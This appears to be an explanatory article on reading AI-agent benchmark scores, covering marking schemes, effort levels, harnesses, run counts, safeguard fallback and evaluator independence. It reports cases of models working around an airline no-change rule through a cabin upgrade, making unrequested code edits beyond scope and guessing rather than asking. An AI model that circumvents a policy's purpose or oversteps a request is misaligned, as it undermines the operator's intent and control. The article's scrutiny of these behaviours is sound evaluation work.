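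Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 34 jobs, each with a 20-hour limit and five runs. One job asks the agent to rebuild the version-control program git in another programming language, and another asks it to train a weather forecasting model. This is the row in Anthropic's table that comes closest to the claim that Fable 5.2 works on ambiguous problems "for days", but 20 hours is less than a day. The git job also has an obvious standard of success, since the original program already exists.

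### FrontierCode: code that a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode comes much closer to measuring judgement. Maintainers are the developers who look after a project and decide which outside contributions to accept, or merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) asked more than 20 maintainers to write tasks from their own projects and define what they would accept. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects, and each task took its author more than 40 hours.

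The agent works alone from a short task description, about a third as long as one in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing and style. Lu and colleagues keep the descriptions short because they think current models "need far less hand-holding" than older benchmarks give them.

The marking combines several kinds of check:

- Ordinary tests show whether the new code works. Where a good solution uses different names from the reference, a model adjusts the tests to fit it. An agent that chose another name for `get_annotation` should therefore pass.
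- Commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The agent's own tests run against the old, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.
- Scope checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A model reads the changes and marks their quality against written criteria.

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the work, or a lesser sign of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort level, averaged the runs, and reported the level with the best average.

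So Fable 5.2's 49.1% is its average score, not the share of tasks it solved. Blocked solutions score zero and no solution can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of its solutions must have cleared every blocker. The share could be 60%, if those solutions earned 82% of the marks on average. Cognition also calculates this share, called the pass rate, which is more helpful to a manager who wants to know how often the work would be usable.

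The marking can pick up faults that don't yet affect what the user sees. In one task from a C++ project, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 scored zero.

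Zero is a harsh mark for code that works, but the maintainer has the better case here. The instruction was to use the function for every warning, and a warning with four lines is still one warning. A thoughtful colleague would probably have anticipated the problem. With other tasks, it may be fair to attribute such a mark to one maintainer's taste.

To keep such criteria fair, each author tried to pass with deliberately bad work, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't check this on the tasks themselves because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination.

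Version 2.0, from October 2026, puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. The thoroughness criteria cover work that the instructions don't mention but that an agent could infer from them and the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. This tests whether an agent notices a gap and uses the files to resolve it, two of the behaviours a judgement claim implies.

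The gaps between the models are also wider in the new version. On the main set of version 1.1, Astra scored 53.3%, Fable 5.1 50.9% and SWE-2 50.0%. On version 2.0 they scored 42.8%, 32.4% and 23.9%. That may mean Astra is better at inferring what a maintainer wants. But reference solutions in 2.0 also alter 89% more lines than in 1.1, and the projects are 25% larger, so Astra may simply be better at big jobs. Cognition could separate the two explanations by publishing the thoroughness marks on their own. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell the most of the three, so there is no sign that the company tilted the test in its favour.

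Remembering or looking up solutions is less of a problem than it was for SWE-bench. In 80% of the tasks in 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project adopted, so remembering the project's fix is less useful. Cognition also gives zero to runs that took the answer from the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

FrontierCode doesn't measure whether an agent knows when to ask for clarification. It is built around Cognition's ideal of an agent that works from an informal request "without repeated corrections or clarifications". This is close to the strict reading of Anthropic's "without hand-holding", and it is fair as long as the code or the guidelines answer whatever the request leaves unclear. Only the code is marked, not the message to the user, so an agent gains nothing by admitting that it guessed. When a vendor adds its own instruction to avoid unrelated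 cleanup, as OpenAI did for Astra on version 1.1, part of the restraint that the scope checks measure comes from that instruction.

### Senior SWE-Bench: only the goal

Senior SWE-Bench shortens the instructions further, giving the agent only a brief, high-level goal. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other tests of incomplete instructions. The stated goal is complete and correct. The benchmark leaves out supporting details, such as the project's usual practices and the constraints any change has to respect, all of which the agent can find in the project.

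With such a short instruction, two good solutions may differ so much that no fixed set of tests would suit both. Senior SWE-Bench therefore has an agent write new tests for each solution. This avoids the Pylint problem, but it means that different solutions are graded on different tests. If one model scores 40% and another 45%, the second may have done better work, or it may have had easier tests. A tester who relies on such a score should have people mark a sample of the same solutions and check how often their marks agree with the test results.

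Liu and colleagues also point out that the benchmark has no full-information control. A low score is therefore weak evidence about a model's judgement, although a high one would be quite impressive.

Senior SWE-Bench only has tasks where the person who wrote the goal knows everything the task requires but hasn't written it all down. Managers don't always know everything a task requires. For example, the manager with the customer list may never have thought about old customers.

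### τ²-bench and the airline booking

Programming tests rarely involve another person, but τ²-bench puts the agent in customer service, with a model playing the customer. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. It has to find out what the customer wants, decide whether the policy allows it, and act. The score depends mainly on whether the final records match what the benchmark's builders worked out in advance.

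Opus 4.5's airline booking involved two rules from such a policy. Nobody may change the flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, so the expected answer to a distressed customer was a refusal and an unchanged booking. However, any passenger, including those in basic economy, may pay to move to a higher cabin, where the ban no longer applies. Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight, so the records didn't match the expected ones and the benchmark counted a failure.

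Anthropic interprets this as good judgement. The policy allowed both steps, and the customer paid for the upgrade and got the flight. Many human agents would suggest the same thing, and their managers would approve. If Anthropic is right, the benchmark is at fault because its builders overlooked a legitimate solution.

The other reading is that the model defeated the purpose of the rule. Airlines sell cheap tickets that can't be changed so that people who want flexibility pay for it in advance. Suppose a changeable ticket costs $60 more than a basic one, and one passenger in five ends up needing another flight. Passengers who want flexibility pay the $60 when they book. If they can upgrade only when their plans change, they pay $12 on average, and the airline loses an average of $48 on each of them.

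The right reading of the policy depends on what the airline wanted, and a tester can't determine that from the text. A tester could show the policy and the conversation to ten people who manage airline bookings and ask whether they would want their staff to do this. If eight said yes, the benchmark's answer would be wrong and its builders should change it.

A second experiment would test the model itself by adding a sentence to the policy. The sentence would explain that basic fares are cheap because passengers give up the right to make changes, without mentioning upgrades. A model that acts on the purpose of a rule should then refuse the request or pass it to a human colleague, while one that looks only for a permitted sequence of steps would carry on as before. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the workaround when the policy was worded more plainly. That is reassuring about the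 model's obedience, since it wasn't ignoring a ban it understood, but following an explicit ban takes little judgement.

It would also help to see what the model did next. If it had moved the customer back to basic economy after the change and refunded the difference, the upgrade's only purpose would have been to get around the rule.

The failing mark seems too harsh given the policy as written, but the case is still weak support for the claim that Opus 4.5 handles ambiguity. It shows that the model can find a solution nobody had planned, which is the same skill as tracing a bug through several systems. We can't tell whether the model considered what the airline would want, and one booking is too few to show how often it would get that right.

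Ordinary τ²-bench scores also don't measure how well a model handles misleading suggestions from the user, so two models with the same launch score may differ widely in this respect. Customers fairly often propose the wrong remedy with confidence, and a model with good judgement should notice. *XYEval* (2026) ran five models on the benchmark as usual and then again with misleading suggestions from the user. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same without them, at 89.2 and 89.1, but with them Opus 4.8 fell to 79.2 and GPT-5.5 to 68.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell furthest, from 85.6 to 53.8.

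### AutomationBench

AutomationBench is harder to interpret because the launch pages present its scores without describing the tasks or the marking. Anthropic lists it under business workflows and OpenAI under professional work.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. Astra's 41.4% is more than double the 18.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol. Better decisions about unclear requests could explain that jump, but so could the "targeted training for professional environments" that OpenAI says it gave Astra. This row shouldn't count for or against a judgement claim until a tester has checked what the tasks leave out.

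### OSWorld: long jobs on a desktop computer

OSWorld is the main test of computer use. The agent works on a real desktop, where it clicks, types and opens programs as a person would. In the first version, a typical task took a person about two minutes. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was scoring 83.5% on a cleaned-up version, which suggested the problem was nearly solved.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced these with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading the amount off messy receipts and looking up the order in an email account and a bank account. The form is missing an employee detail, which the agent has to find in an old report. An email that arrives halfway through changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency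 that only the user can clear up.

For cases like this, the builders provide a simulated user who knows certain facts about the task and nothing else, and who answers the agent's questions. OSWorld 2.0 is the only test in this group built partly to see whether an agent knows when to stop and ask. The builders found that the models of the time, the strongest of which was Opus 4.8, often guessed instead of asking. The agents also forgot constraints and missed messages that arrived during the work. Astra and Fable 5.2 are newer and may do better, but you can't tell from the headline score whether they do.

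The reason is partial credit. Each task averages about 27 checkpoints, and a program compares the final state of the computer with all of them. A model judges some of the more subjective points, such as whether an email suits the occasion, but these make up only 11.53% of the total score. The partial score is the average share of credit earned. The stricter binary score, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines it, counts a task only if the agent earns all the credit. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but earned full credit on only 20.6% of the tasks.

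Both launch tables report partial scores. An agent might file the expense claim almost perfectly but guess at the inconsistency instead of asking about it. If that affects one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, the agent loses less than 4% of the marks, even though the claim is wrong and the accounts department will send it back. An agent that averages 89.3% could therefore have a high or a rather low rate of fully completed tasks. The binary score on tasks that require the agent to ask a question would be far more useful for checking a claim about judgement.

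Extra questions, on the other hand, barely lower the score, because marking is based on the final state of the computer and a simulated user doesn't get annoyed. An agent that asked about every receipt could score as well as one that asked a single good question. Scores also depend on who plays the user. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same model served as agent, simulated user and judge, and a model may communicate more easily with a copy of itself than with a busy person in accounts.

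OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra therefore took about 47% less time. The times come from simulations of how fast the models respond, so a customer's may differ. We can infer little about judgement from speed alone, because an agent can finish faster by making fewer pointless clicks or by skipping checks it should have made.

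These scores use the offline set, a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access. This makes the test easier to repeat, because websites don't change between runs, but the scores don't cover all 108 tasks. Readers also can't compare them with the November table, which uses the offline set of version 2.1. Astra scores 79.5% in that table, but the seven-point difference between its two scores isn't evidence that the model improved, because the test changed too. Fable 5.2 leads the November table with 89.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Fable 5.1 at 83.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5%.

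### Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI also lists Agents' Last Exam among its computer-use results. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. Its builders worked with over 250 people from those industries and chose long tasks whose results a program can verify. When the benchmark appeared in June, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average.

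Astra scores 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 55.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%. These figures are much higher than the 1%, but they cover more than the hardest tier and may also use a different measure. In *AgentTime* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, a checker marks each task from 0 to 1, and only a 1 is a full pass. An agent that earned 0.6 on every task would score 60% by the average mark and 0% by full passes. OpenAI doesn't label which of the two its table shows.

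The emphasis on verifiable results also limits which tasks the benchmarks can include. Automatic checking requires a known right result, so the builders have to favour tasks where professionals would agree on one. Much of what people call judgement concerns tasks where they would disagree. *AgentTime* also gives zero to any run that leaves nothing to mark, so an agent that stopped to ask an essential question and got no reply would score no higher than one that crashed.

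### What each test can reveal

The table covers five of the six behaviours that a judgement claim implies. It omits weighing competing goals, because none of these tests appears to run the same task with the priorities reversed.

| Test | What a score can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro | Whether the agent finds and fixes a bug, if it hasn't seen the answer | Whether it asks when it should, or chooses sensible defaults (faulty tests can fail a good one) |
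| Terminal-Bench 4 | Whether it finds a way to a goal that the instructions spell out | How it deals with missing instructions |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether it infers unstated requirements from the code and limits its changes | Whether it knows when to ask, or tells the user what it assumed |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Whether it can work out from the project what a short goal implies | Whether a failure comes from poor inference or poor programming |
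| τ²-bench | Whether it follows a written policy while dealing with a customer | Whether it respects the purpose of a rule, or resists a customer's bad advice |
| AutomationBench | Which model does better on a set of business tasks | Which behaviour made the difference |
| OSWorld 2.0 and 2.1 | Whether it keeps track of a long job; on some tasks, whether it asks the user | Whether it asks too much; from the partial score alone, how often a wrong guess spoiled the job |
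| Agents' Last Exam | Whether it produces a correct result in long professional work | Whether it understood an unclear request or guessed well |

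## Repeating a launch score outside the vendor's set-up

A tester who repeats a launch test can get a lower score even if the company didn't exaggerate. The two tests may have used different model versions, effort levels, harnesses, instructions, numbers of runs, tasks, marking methods or safeguards. These eight conditions are worth checking in that order, since the first few take minutes to check and explain many mismatches.

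A footnote in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* is a good example of how to report such conditions. For one programming benchmark, it lists the harness (mini-SWE-agent), the cloud service that hosted the tasks, the number of attempts per task (five) and the model that took over when a safeguard blocked a request.

### Model version and effort level

One name can cover several models. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its programming interface and in Codex differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, but that difference can change which company ranks first. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's table compares Astra's 57.9% with the Fable score. That is the right comparison for a customer who can't get Mythos,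 but it doesn't show that OpenAI has the better model. In two other rows, ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, OpenAI prints Mythos scores in the Fable columns, so a tester who ran Fable might well get lower scores.

A customer also has to choose an effort level. Each of Astra's scores is its maximum at any effort level, so two rows of the table may come from different settings. Running everything at the highest setting doesn't solve this, because a model's best score may come at a lower one. On FrontierCode 1.1, for example, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort.

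Anthropic attributes the fall to changes nobody had asked for. As effort rose, Fable 5.1 got more of the code right, but it also made more small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. FrontierCode's scope checks fail a solution for such changes. A tester who wants to know whether a model respects the limits of a request should test several effort levels, because more computation may make it overstep more often.

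Reporting the best of several levels also raises the score slightly by luck. If a model is equally good at all five levels and each measured score has a standard error of about 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the level from one set of runs and reporting the score from a fresh set.

The effort setting can determine whether a model outscores another. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic reported that at medium effort, Opus 4.5 only matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but used 76% fewer output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces). At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher. Someone who tested only at medium effort would have missed that lead.

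### Harness and added instructions

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". OpenAI says the changes don't specifically target the benchmark, but it doesn't name them in the footnote. To measure their effect, a tester would need to run Astra with and without them and give Opus 5 equivalent settings where possible.

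A harness can greatly change a model's score. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave its models the documents as extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, which built the test, gave Fable 5 the documents as images, and it scored 57.9%. Safeguards may account for some of the gap, but Anthropic warns that all models score substantially lower when they have to read the original pages.

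Testers can reasonably run each model in its own vendor's harness or run every model in the same one. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard has run Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, which is a fair comparison for someone choosing between the two products. Artificial Analysis (2026), the model-ranking company, runs its knowledge-work tests in its own harness, Stirrup. Using one harness for every model removes a difference between them, although even a neutral harness may happen to suit the way one model works.

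Scores also depend on the computers that host the tasks. Anthropic writes that earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were very sensitive to time limits and memory. Version 4.0 allows more time and memory, though Anthropic thinks the choice of hosting provider may still affect a few tasks. Anthropic's own results now agree fairly well with the public leaderboard, about as closely as a tester should hope for. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%.

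For FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave Astra a standing message about clean, mergeable code. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested edits, but it reported the score without one. Astra's 53.3% and Fable 5.1's 50.9% therefore come from different tests of restraint. Comparing the models requires four sets of runs, with each model tested with and without added instructions. The runs without them matter more for a claim about judgement, because the company is claiming that the model doesn't need them.

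### Number of runs

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so its score depends on how many runs the tester made and how they combined the results. Two measures with similar names can give very different scores for the same runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of k runs, while pass^k is the share it solves in all k.

If an agent has a 60% chance of solving any task and its runs are independent, it will fail three times in a row 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so its pass@3 is 94%. It will succeed three times in a row 22% of the time (0.6³), which is its pass^3. Pass@3 is the right measure when somebody can pick out the successful attempt, as with the parallel attempts at Anthropic's engineering exam. Pass^k is the relevant measure for the billing systems that an agent merges over a weekend, because nobody will run that job three times and keep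 the best result.

Real runs aren't independent in this way. If an agent always solved the same 60% of the tasks and never solved the rest, pass@3 and pass^3 would both be 60%. The average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time, so the tester needs the results for each task.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and those answers were used to calculate pass^4, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct. If a model gets five of the six right, five of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake, so its pass^4 for that question is 33%, although it is right 83% of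 the time. A family's score is its four pass^4 results multiplied together, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged only 86% on the family measure. The running cases drop further than their single-try scores would suggest:

| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
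| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

If GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 right only 59% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A single run doesn't show which kind a question is, and the second kind is harder for a user to plan around.

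These rates won't apply to office work, because the builders kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, the models had no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. But the difference between being usually right and always right matters a great deal when a model acts on its own judgement. If an agent asks before deleting records in 90% of jobs, and the jobs are independent, it has a 12% chance of asking every time over 20 jobs.

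Effort also affects consistency, and one model's results don't predict the next model's. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points on the family measure, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost at least 18.

### What a two-point lead is worth

Even a score from a perfectly repeated set-up is an estimate, because the tasks are a sample. If a model solves 232 of 300 tasks, with one run each, its score is 77.3%. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of tasks, or 2.4 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 72.6% to 82.1%.

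Suppose a rival solves 238 of 300 different tasks of the same kind, or 79.3%. It leads by 2 points, but the errors in both scores affect the difference. The standard error of the lead is √(2.42² + 2.34²), or about 3.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 4.6 points behind to 8.6 points ahead, so the rival could be clearly better or somewhat worse. Each model would have to attempt more than 3,200 tasks to distinguish a 2-point lead from chance. Fewer are usually enough if both models attempt the same tasks and the results are compared task by task.

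The simple formula fails near the ends of the scale, since a model that solved all 300 tasks would get an interval of zero width. Kelly and colleagues avoid this by using the Wilson interval for the share of families a model can solve at least once. When a model solves all 136 families, the interval runs from 97.3% to 100%.

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the 66 tasks and gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for its models. If Astra's standard error is also 1.6 points, the interval for the lead runs from about −2 to +7 points. OpenAI can fairly say that Astra scored higher, but the table isn't enough evidence that Astra is better at this kind of work.

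Anthropic's standard errors probably understate the uncertainty about terminal work in general. They match what the formula gives when each of the 990 runs counts as a separate piece of evidence. That is fine for predicting the result of rerunning the same 66 tasks, but fifteen runs of one task provide much less evidence about terminal work in general than one run each of fifteen tasks. If Fable 5.1 solved each task either every time or never, the standard error would be about 6 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points there and attributes most of the uncertainty to the tasks. A tester with money for 300 runs would usually learn more from adding tasks than from repeating them, unless the question is about consistency.

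### Task subset and marking

Dropping tasks from a benchmark can be legitimate, but it matters whether the tester chose the exclusions before seeing the model's results. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild an existing program, and Anthropic excluded 34 of its 200 tasks because the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden checks. On a set of legal tasks from Harvey, Anthropic left out 16 of 1,251 for faulty data and states that it identified them before testing. Anyone repeating a launch score should look for a statement like this and be more cautious about a subset without one.

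Changes to the grading are harder to judge. OpenAI writes that its OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude models use the official settings, and "not the modified tasks and modified grading" in the Fable 5.1 system card. This wording suggests that Anthropic made the test easier. Anthropic says it used the benchmark's August release with its creators' later fixes, plus fixes to the task set-up and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported to them. It also reran two earlier Claude models under the same conditions, which keeps the comparison among its own models fair.

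Both choices are defensible. OpenAI's scores for Claude come from runs that the benchmark's creators reproduced for the official leaderboard, so readers can look them up. Anthropic's scores come from a repaired version of the test with fewer known faults. But a company tends to find faults by reading its own model's failures, so the repairs are more likely to recover points for that model than for a rival. Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's runs and 70.2% in OpenAI's table. The five-point gap can't all be attributed to the repairs, because OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that work offline.

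Anthropic also reports the share of tasks completed in full, a stricter measure that OpenAI's table leaves out. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the partial credit on OSWorld but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks.

When a model grades a test, using a different model as the judge changes the scores. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 because the original judge was no longer available. Anthropic cites the benchmark's finding that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. A tester using a different judge can therefore check the ranking but not the percentage scores Anthropic reported.

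On HealthBench Professional, which covers medical questions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for the same model differ by about as much as a typical launch-day lead. Anthropic reports 62.1% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran the test itself, using GPT-5.4 as judge and adjusting for answer length, and got 58.1%. Astra scored 63.4% under OpenAI's procedure, so it leads Fable by 5.3 points using OpenAI's figure for Fable and by 1.3 using Anthropic's. The 5.3-point comparison is better because OpenAI marked both models in the same way.

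Some corrections make a benchmark fairer but less useful for testing judgement. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics test, because reviewers had flagged them as underspecified, ambiguous or misprinted. This is sensible for measuring physics, but it makes the score even weaker evidence of how a model copes with an unclear question. By contrast, Anthropic did not change the marking on the programming test DeepSWE. It reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes failed because it read an ambiguous task more thoroughly than the hidden tests allowed for. An outsider would need to see those solutions to know whether this was good judgement or overreach.

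Even a careful description of how a test was graded can be wrong. The Fable 5 system card described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but Anthropic (2026) admitted in a changelog dated 25 June that it hadn't yet made the change when it produced the published scores.

### When a safeguard hands the task to another model

The last condition can change which model a tester is testing. Smaller programs called classifiers screen what users send to Fable for danger. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. A flagged request either got a refusal or went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, a handover called fallback.

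DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the handover happened automatically in Claude Code, where the harness recorded it in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Through the API, testers got a refusal and had to either retry on Opus 4.8 or count a failure. They chose between a "pure" score, meant to measure Fable 5 alone, and a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks.

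The score can be counted in three ways, because a practical score can treat a blocked task in two ways. Suppose the classifiers flag 8 of 100 tasks, Fable solves 69 of the other 92, and Opus 4.8 solves 4 of the 8 flagged tasks.

| Scoring | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out flagged tasks | 69 of 92 = 75% | How good is the model when it does the work itself? |
| Count the fallback's answers | 73 of 100 = 73% | What does a customer get with fallback switched on? |
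| Count flagged tasks as failures | 69 of 100 = 69% | What does a customer get with fallback switched off? |

Counting refusals as failures can change a score slightly or greatly. The testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. Its overall index was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

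Leaving out flagged tasks can also skew a score, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. The fair comparison is with other models' scores on the same tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those tasks.

When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with fallback on, the model handed over about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be true because ordinary users ask fewer biology questions than benchmark builders do. Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of only 2% on the office tasks in GDPval-AA.

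The measured share of work done by fallback models depends on the unit counted as well as the benchmark. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, which readers can't compare with 8% of tasks. In Anthropic's multi-agent runs of ProgramBench, a fallback model took at least one turn in 72% of the runs but fewer than 1% of all turns.

To check a judgement claim, a tester has to know which model made each decision. If Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable halfway through the customer list and deletes the old customers, the deletion shouldn't count against Fable. Where 72% of runs include a fallback, excluding all of those runs would discard too much data. The tester can instead find the handover in the log and exclude only the decisions that the fallback model made or that depended on its work.

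The test date also belongs in the record. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, it began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A tester who repeated a biology-heavy benchmark after that could get a better score for "Fable 5" even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

The gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores shows roughly how much the safeguards lower performance. R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 80.0% and Mythos 5 at 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but at 84.3% and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The safeguards apparently had little effect on ordinary software repair and a larger one on command-line work.

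### Independent rankings

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". To OpenAI's credit, its launch table also shows that Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1).

The next day, 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2. It added two tests of knowledge work and document reading, dropped GPQA Diamond because models were already scoring near the maximum, and gave more weight to tests with unpublished tasks. Artificial Analysis says it had planned parts of the update for months and held the release back to keep the index stable during major launches.

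By version 5, on 27 October, the order had reversed. Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58, Astra second at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third at 55. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists Fable 5.1 at 53, down from 66 at launch. The score fell because the test had become harder, not because the model had become worse. The test's contents also now suited Astra better.

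The choice of tests in version 5 is enough to explain the reversal. On the scores that Cognition and OpenAI published, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 10.4 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and 12.0 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which each make up 15% of version 5. It also leads by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10%, and by 10.0 on AutomationBench, which makes up 5%. Weighted, these leads add up to about 4 points before counting the other five tests. Artificial Analysis may get somewhat different scores in its own runs.

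Index scores are therefore comparable only within one version. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Fable 5's score as 60 when Opus 5 launched in July, and in September Fable 5 scored 62. Comparing Astra's 61.2 with Fable 5's June score instead of its September score would overstate the gap by nearly three points.

Evaluators also disagree within the same month. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, ranked it first on its own benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks, with 19.3% against 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that safety classifiers lowered both models' scores, so they published a second ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They argue that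 either ranking could count as correct. But the second ranking also gives partial credit on legal and financial tasks, so a reader can't tell how much of any change comes from removing those three fields.

None of this tests the judgement claim itself. The closest measure in version 5 is a 5% weight for not making up facts, which rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. This is worth checking separately, because a model can score well on accuracy and still give wrong answers when it should hold back. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on the same knowledge test but 15th for how often it held back instead of giving a wrong answer. An agent that answers when it doesn't know may also guess what an ambiguous task means when it should ask.

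### Who pays the evaluators and who gets early access

Artificial Analysis writes that it "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic paid for the work. Even if it didn't, early access is valuable because it lets an evaluator publish on launch day, when interest is highest. An evaluator that embarrassed a company might not get early access next time.

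The results show little sign of that pressure. Artificial Analysis put in its headline that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, reported a higher fallback rate than Anthropic's average, and later ranked Astra above Fable 5.1. A direct statement about payment, and about whether Anthropic could see or veto results before publication, would still be better than making readers infer independence from the tone.

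Other evaluators have more visible commercial ties. Cognition built FrontierCode, sells a coding agent that runs on Astra, trains a competing model and supplied a quote for OpenAI's launch page. Harvey, which also appears on that page as a satisfied customer, built the legal benchmark that Anthropic reports. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 19.1% of the public tasks. In an outside check by Artificial Analysis, it did so on 16.7% of 120 tasks that Harvey had held back. The two tests used different effort levels and harnesses, and with only 120 tasks a gap of 2.4 points could easily be chance, so the outside result broadly supports Anthropic's.

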